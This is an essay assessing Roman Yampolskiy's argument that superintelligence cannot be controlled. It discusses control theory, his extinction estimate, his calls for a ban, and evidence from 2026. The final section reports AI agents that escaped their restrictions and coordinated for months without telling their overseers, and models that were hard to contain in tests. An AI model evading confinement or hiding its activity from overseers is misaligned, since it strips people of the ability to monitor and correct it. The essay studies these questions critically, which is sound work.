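*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a set of constraints under which agent safety is decidable, and shows that removing any one of them makes it undecidable. Developers in a hurry may not want to accept the drawbacks of such restrictions. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and holds that a restricted system would not be an AGI at all, but this is because he defines AGI as capable of open-ended self-modification. People can do the full range of human intellectual tasks without being able to rewrite their brains, and it isn't clear why a machine would need to rewrite itself to do the same.

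### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps a system in a desired state despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem about any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" and concluded that such a regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot control one.

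The theorem proves less than the word "model" suggests. It shows roughly that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, which is much less than understanding how the system works. The AI researcher John Wentworth, quoted in the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, calls Conant and Ashby's claim "simply false" if "model" has its usual meaning. Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the proof also covers only limited settings.

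Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, observe that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. They prove a different theorem, that an observer can always *interpret* a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The model in that interpretation can be simpler than the environment, so these theorems don't show that people would need a complete model of a superintelligence to keep it within bounds.

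Yampolskiy has a better point in the related law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. A superintelligence, unlike a room with a thermostat, might look for ways around its keepers and find some that they had no response to. We can't tell from the law how many of those ways the keepers could block in advance, because that depends on the particular design.

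He also quotes an argument that certain regulators, such as simple thermostats, can never be perfect. A simple thermostat acts only when the temperature has drifted from its setting. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would receive no information about what to correct, so it must always allow some error. This is true, but thermostats keep houses comfortable despite that error.

Many of the other borrowed results have the same limitation. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. So no machine can satisfy every ideal we have for combining human preferences, but a machine could fall short of that without killing anyone. Yampolskiy claims that solving the control problem would disprove several established theorems, but this would be true only if control required an exact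 solution to the problems those theorems are about. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes such results more modestly as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for researchers.

### Three claims about control

Yampolskiy moves between claiming that nobody has shown that control is possible, that perfect control is impossible, and that no adequate control is possible. The third claim is the most important. He says people will fail to find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist".

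The claim that nobody has shown control to be possible is well supported. Yampolskiy searched the literature and found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. The optimists he quotes mostly offer opinions, such as Tobias Baumann's estimate of an 80% chance that AI systems will be aligned with their operators in a narrow sense. He therefore argues that the burden of proof is on those who think the problem can be solved.

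This is a sensible rule for deciding what to build, because anyone who wants to make a machine that could kill everyone should first give the rest of us good reason to think it won't. But we can't use the rule to determine whether the problem has a solution. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about how hard it is. Yampolskiy also writes that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible, at least in theory, would definitively disprove his findings, but he hasn't mathematically proved his own claim that it is impossible.

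His arguments do support the claim that perfect control is impossible, largely because we can't be perfectly certain about any complicated machine.

Yampolskiy also argues that adequate control is impossible because whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. We would then need a controlled superintelligence before we could build one, and so on forever. But he asserts this premise without proving it, and his own example of babies and their parents counts partly against it, since babies get adults far more intelligent than themselves to look after them. Yampolskiy answers that babies are safe but not in control, and asks whether humanity wants to live like that. This is a serious question about what kind of future would be acceptable, but in asking it he concedes that safety without control is possible.

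He also argues that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, so the chance of picking one at random is infinitely small. But developers don't choose designs at random. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, and people can still write books because they choose the letters deliberately.

His remaining premise, which he had already argued for in 2016, is that partial safety is not enough. Where human survival is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the spoken version of this argument into separate premises. According to the argument, controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like building a "perpetual safety machine" and would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

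Not every bug is fatal, and engineers add layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence would search for a combination of bugs that defeats all the layers. But even though extinction is all-or-nothing, its probability can be higher or lower, and a 1% chance that everyone dies, while terrible, is far better than a 50% chance.

His premise is more plausible over long periods. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year it is about 90%, but over enough centuries any constant risk brings the chance of survival close to zero. But the risk need not be constant. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow as the machines become more capable, and he may be right,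 but this does not follow from any of the theorems he borrows.

He doesn't hold to the premise consistently either. Near the end of the paper he recommends looking into collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, which might keep people in partial control, and he asks for more effort and funding for safety research. "We may not ever get to 100% safe AI," he writes, but we can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts".

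## How the claim was received, and how it stands in 2026

Taylor & Francis announced the book in February 2024 under the headline *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. The headline is a fair summary of Yampolskiy's literature search, except that his claim is about superintelligence, not all AI.

Reporters picked up one sentence in particular: "We are facing an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe." The "event" is the development of superintelligence, as Yampolskiy says a few lines later, and he adds that the outcome could be prosperity or extinction. A hurried reader could think he is calling the catastrophe itself almost guaranteed.

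The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says* closely followed the announcement, and Newsweek mostly quoted it. Earth.com's *Lawless superintelligence* (2024) went further and suggested that AI might already be beyond our control. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* had the most dramatic opening, which warned that "apocalypse awaits" if the world doesn't stop developing AI.

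Courthouse News also asked Yampolskiy how the catastrophe would happen. He replied by email that it was not guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share our values by default. The article quotes the book's gloomier version of the "almost guaranteed" passage, in which he calls the situation "high-risk, negative-reward". So the reporters misread a sentence, but their reading was not far from his opinion.

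Few people seem to have reviewed Yampolskiy's book independently. The publisher's page carries praise from James Barrat, who wrote an earlier book on the dangers of AI, and from the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Yampolskiy. The philosopher Marcus Arvan calls the book extremely valuable but says only that AI is "likely to become uncontrollable", a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's. Most people who know the thesis probably first heard it on a podcast.

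### What the 99.9% means

In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gave Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century. The figure became well known in 2024 through the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*. Fridman introduced him as putting the probability at "99.99 and many more nines percent", and said that the engineers he talks to usually put it between 1% and 20%. When Fridman asked for the probability, Yampolskiy asked about the time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy did not immediately give a number, but compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine.

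As a forecast, 99.9% within a hundred years is quite specific. It equals a constant risk of about 6.7% a year, since 0.933^100 is about 0.001. A forecast of 99% would equal about 4.5% a year and leave humanity ten times the chance of surviving. A forecaster needs a reason to choose one figure over the other. Forecasters are calibrated if their 99% predictions come true about 99 times in 100.

Yampolskiy doesn't use the number in this way. In September 2026 Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), asked whether he had changed his odds of 99%. Yampolskiy answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" and that the individual nines aren't connected to any property of a model. The show notes to the episode, *Don't Build Gods*, describe the 99% as an impossibility claim and not a calibrated forecast, and the transcript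 supports this. He had been less clear with Info-Tech Research Group, where he talked as if new events could add more nines.

Yampolskiy claims that if people build general superintelligence, they will not be able to control it. A forecast of extinction also requires the chance that someone builds it and the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of building it this century is 80%, that control then fails 99% of the time, and that half of those failures kill everyone within the century. The chance of extinction from this cause is then 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 40%. Someone could therefore accept Yampolskiy's claim about control almost completely and still put the chance of extinction far below 99.9%.

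He recognises that losing control does not have to mean extinction. He told Fridman that people might be safe but in charge of nothing, "like animals in a zoo". He also discusses suffering risks, in which people would wish they were dead, and "ikigai risks", in which machines do every job and people lose their sense of purpose. Ikigai is a Japanese word for what makes life worth living.

A forecast should also allow for mistakes in the forecaster's own argument. Suppose Yampolskiy is 90% sure that his impossibility argument is sound, and that control would fail half the time if it isn't. Then his probability that control fails should be 95%, before accounting for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. People have wrongly declared things impossible before, so a forecast of 99.9% requires extraordinary confidence in an argument with several disputed steps.

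Ranking his figure alongside other researchers' estimates, as newspapers often do, is therefore misleading. He is partly responsible, because he expresses an impossibility as a percentage and then moves quickly from a claim about control to one about extinction. After explaining the 99% to Hagens, he added that it would be "a question of time" before a superintelligence decided to do something with us. This prediction doesn't follow from the impossibility of control.

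### From a pause to a permanent ban

Yampolskiy's policy advice has become much stricter. In 2016 he doubted that a ban could work, since someone might build the first AGI in a garage. In a 2020 paper he argued that advanced AI can't be "fully" controlled, and he kept that qualification in the journal version (Yampolskiy, 2022). His recommendations were also moderate. He wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI, and he urged more work on safety.

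In March 2023 Yampolskiy signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That September he spoke to a committee of the Kentucky legislature. In his slides, *Future with AI* (Yampolskiy, 2023), he presented the control problem as a bipartisan issue and said he was not a lobbyist. In 2024 he told Fridman that the only way to win the game was not to play it. In 2026 he told Hagens that a pause is not enough and that the ban on general superintelligence must be permanent.

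Yampolskiy would still allow narrow tools, even superhuman ones. His usual example is protein folding (working out a protein's shape), which researchers largely solved with a specialised system. On the podcast Triggernometry (2026), he proposed curing cancer the same way, one disease at a time, with a person deciding when to use each tool.

It is hard to say where narrow tools end. Yampolskiy told Hagens that stopping general superintelligence means not training on all the data and not making a system as capable as possible as soon as possible. Read literally, that would rule out the large language models behind existing chatbots, which are general but not yet superintelligent. He told Fridman in 2024 that such systems were already smarter than an average person, averaged over common human tasks. A treaty would need a more definite threshold, such as a limit on computing power or on what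 a model can do in tests.

A ban may look more practical to him now because so few countries are at the frontier. He told Hagens that only the United States and China can currently train the most advanced models, and he wants both governments to press their companies to stop at the same time. He appeals to their self-interest, arguing that whoever builds something more capable than all humans combined will no longer be in charge, so leaders who want to keep power should not build it. This argument has the advantage of not requiring the two governments to like each other, but it works only if both believe that control will fail. A government that saw a 20% chance of controlling superintelligence might be tempted to gamble on building it, especially if it thought its rival would.

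Konstantin Kisin, co-host of Triggernometry, raised the familiar objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Yampolskiy called this "the dumbest argument ever" and compared it to killing all your friends because someone else might do it. Kisin then made the stronger argument that AI will be a powerful weapon before it becomes uncontrollable, and a country without it could lose a war. Yampolskiy conceded that this makes sense for the short period in which AI remains a tool below human level. This is a large concession because nobody knows when that period will end, and each government has a reason to keep developing AI until it does.

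A permanent ban would be harder to keep than Yampolskiy suggested when he told Hagens that "not doing things is very easy." It would have to restrain not just one person but every capable government and company, in every decade, while computers get cheaper. It would also have to last as long as his "perpetual safety machine", and his own pessimism about security systems gives reason to doubt that it could. One advantage of a ban is that inspectors who find a forbidden training run before it finishes can stop it and keep enforcing the ban, whereas people may get no second chance with a superintelligence.

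He mentioned some encouraging signs to Hagens, including a federal ban on a few models and a letter from workers at the leading AI companies. Both fall well short of what he wants. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, but the company restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposes a general pause.

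### Followers and critics

Remmelt Ellen, who helped summarise Yampolskiy's paper on LessWrong in 2022, defends a different impossibility argument, which he credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. It begins with machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. Such machinery needs conditions that people could not survive, such as the extreme heat and toxic chemicals used to make computer chips. Parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them persist will become more common, as in biological evolution. Over time the machines would make the Earth unlivable for us, even if nobody had given them that goal and their designers had tried to prevent it.

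This argument doesn't depend on Rice's theorem or on paradoxical orders, and it draws attention to the long run, where a well-meaning first design might not help. But its conclusion is not logically necessary. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that India's Hindu majority has refrained from eating cows for many generations, although cows are edible and people are cleverer than cows. Ellen objects to such analogies because self-sufficient machines would not depend on us or share our evolutionary history, which is a good reason to distrust the comparison. Whether a superintelligence could notice and correct harmful changes in its own machinery remains open, however, and the argument holds only if it could not.

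Others share Yampolskiy's alarm but do not claim that control is impossible. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon would be "a death sentence" if developers used methods and understanding similar to today's. Both men would refuse to build it now, but a much better method could give Soares a reason to reconsider, whereas Yampolskiy would expect that method to fail too.

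For the same reason, Yampolskiy's thesis may discourage the research that would test it. In 2024 he tried to prevent this by calling uncontrollability a reason for more people to "dig deeper". But on Triggernometry in 2026, he said that control is not a question of money or time, and that anyone who promises to solve it for a million dollars is lying. He also said that safety research had stopped at filters and lists of forbidden topics, which is unfair to researchers who study the insides of neural networks or change how models behave through training.

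The two positions are compatible if the purpose of research is to gain time and make weaker systems safer, not to control superintelligence. Yampolskiy told Hagens that the restrictions companies put on their models make the models "safer, not safe" and gain time. He now works on further impossibility proofs. But if he is wrong about impossibility, persuading talented people to give up on control would be a serious mistake.

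Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt the premises of the debate over existential risk from AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that many assumed machines would become conscious, defined AGI poorly, and ignored the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. They object to calculated probabilities of disaster because these make speculation look precise. Their examples include Yampolskiy's argument that the first AGI is very unlikely to be safe.

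Their criticism applies well to the 99.9% figure but less to the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence if it existed, since that claim doesn't require machines to be conscious or to arrive by any particular date. Their literature search also dates from September 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Hagens raised a version of their point about resources with Yampolskiy, asking whether shortages of energy and materials might slow AI down. Yampolskiy agreed that resources are limited but thought AI was too close to human level for the limits to matter in time.

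Bareis and colleagues also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Yampolskiy openly wants to redirect attention. He says he told a climate conference to prioritise according to the timelines, because superintelligence would arrive in two or three years, while the planet might take a hundred to become unlivable. The strength of that advice depends on his timeline and his confidence that the danger is real.

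The last chapter of the 2024 book is about scepticism, which Yampolskiy also discussed at length in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023). In interviews since, when people ask how a superintelligence would kill us, he compares us to squirrels, which could not foresee guns or traps. When Kisin suggested writing the preservation of humanity into the code, Yampolskiy replied that developers train these systems on data and don't write their behaviour line by line. Fridman proposed defending against AI as we defend against hackers. Yampolskiy thought this would work for a while, but that the attacker needs only one weakness and the gap in intelligence would eventually be too large.

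These are good replies to people who think the problem is easy, but not to those who think it is hard yet solvable. Yampolskiy was also wrong to tell Hagens that there is "no really counterargument so far", because Cambridge's CSER and the commenters on LessWrong had published counterarguments years earlier.

### What the evidence of late 2026 can show

Hagens also asked about a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents broke out of their restrictions. Yampolskiy said that thousands of agents had worked together for four months without telling the people in charge, though the show notes refer to seven hundred agents on an unsanctioned message board. He saw the incident as confirmation of his 2012 paper on confinement. It does confirm that capable agents can escape from a real restricted environment, which was a speculative worry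 in 2012, but not that they could escape from every possible one.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also doubted that its own methods would reveal a higher risk, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

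This supports part of Yampolskiy's argument. If a model is safe mostly because it is weak, people can't count on it staying safe as it gets stronger. Someone would have to replace the protection that weakness now provides. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic had not yet done so, but it doesn't suggest that doing so is impossible.

A month later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Yampolskiy had made a similar point to Hagens in September. He said developers used to test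 a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system is already dangerous during the test.

The employees know things about these models that outsiders don't, so their fears deserve attention. But Axios reported what people believe about particular models, and the employees disagree about whether anyone can fix those models.

No number of such reports can settle whether control of superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy's claim covers every design anyone could build, and the reports describe a few designs from 2026. We should expect failures like these if control is impossible, but also if it is possible and nobody has yet worked out how. If such failures are 90% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second, someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of impossibility to only about 53%.

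Yampolskiy told Fridman that developers might do a good job with the next few models and still fail later, so a well-behaved model in 2027 would be only weak evidence against his claim. But governments can decide whether a company should build a much stronger model next year without knowing whether control is impossible. For that decision, it matters more that METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in the models Anthropic already had.
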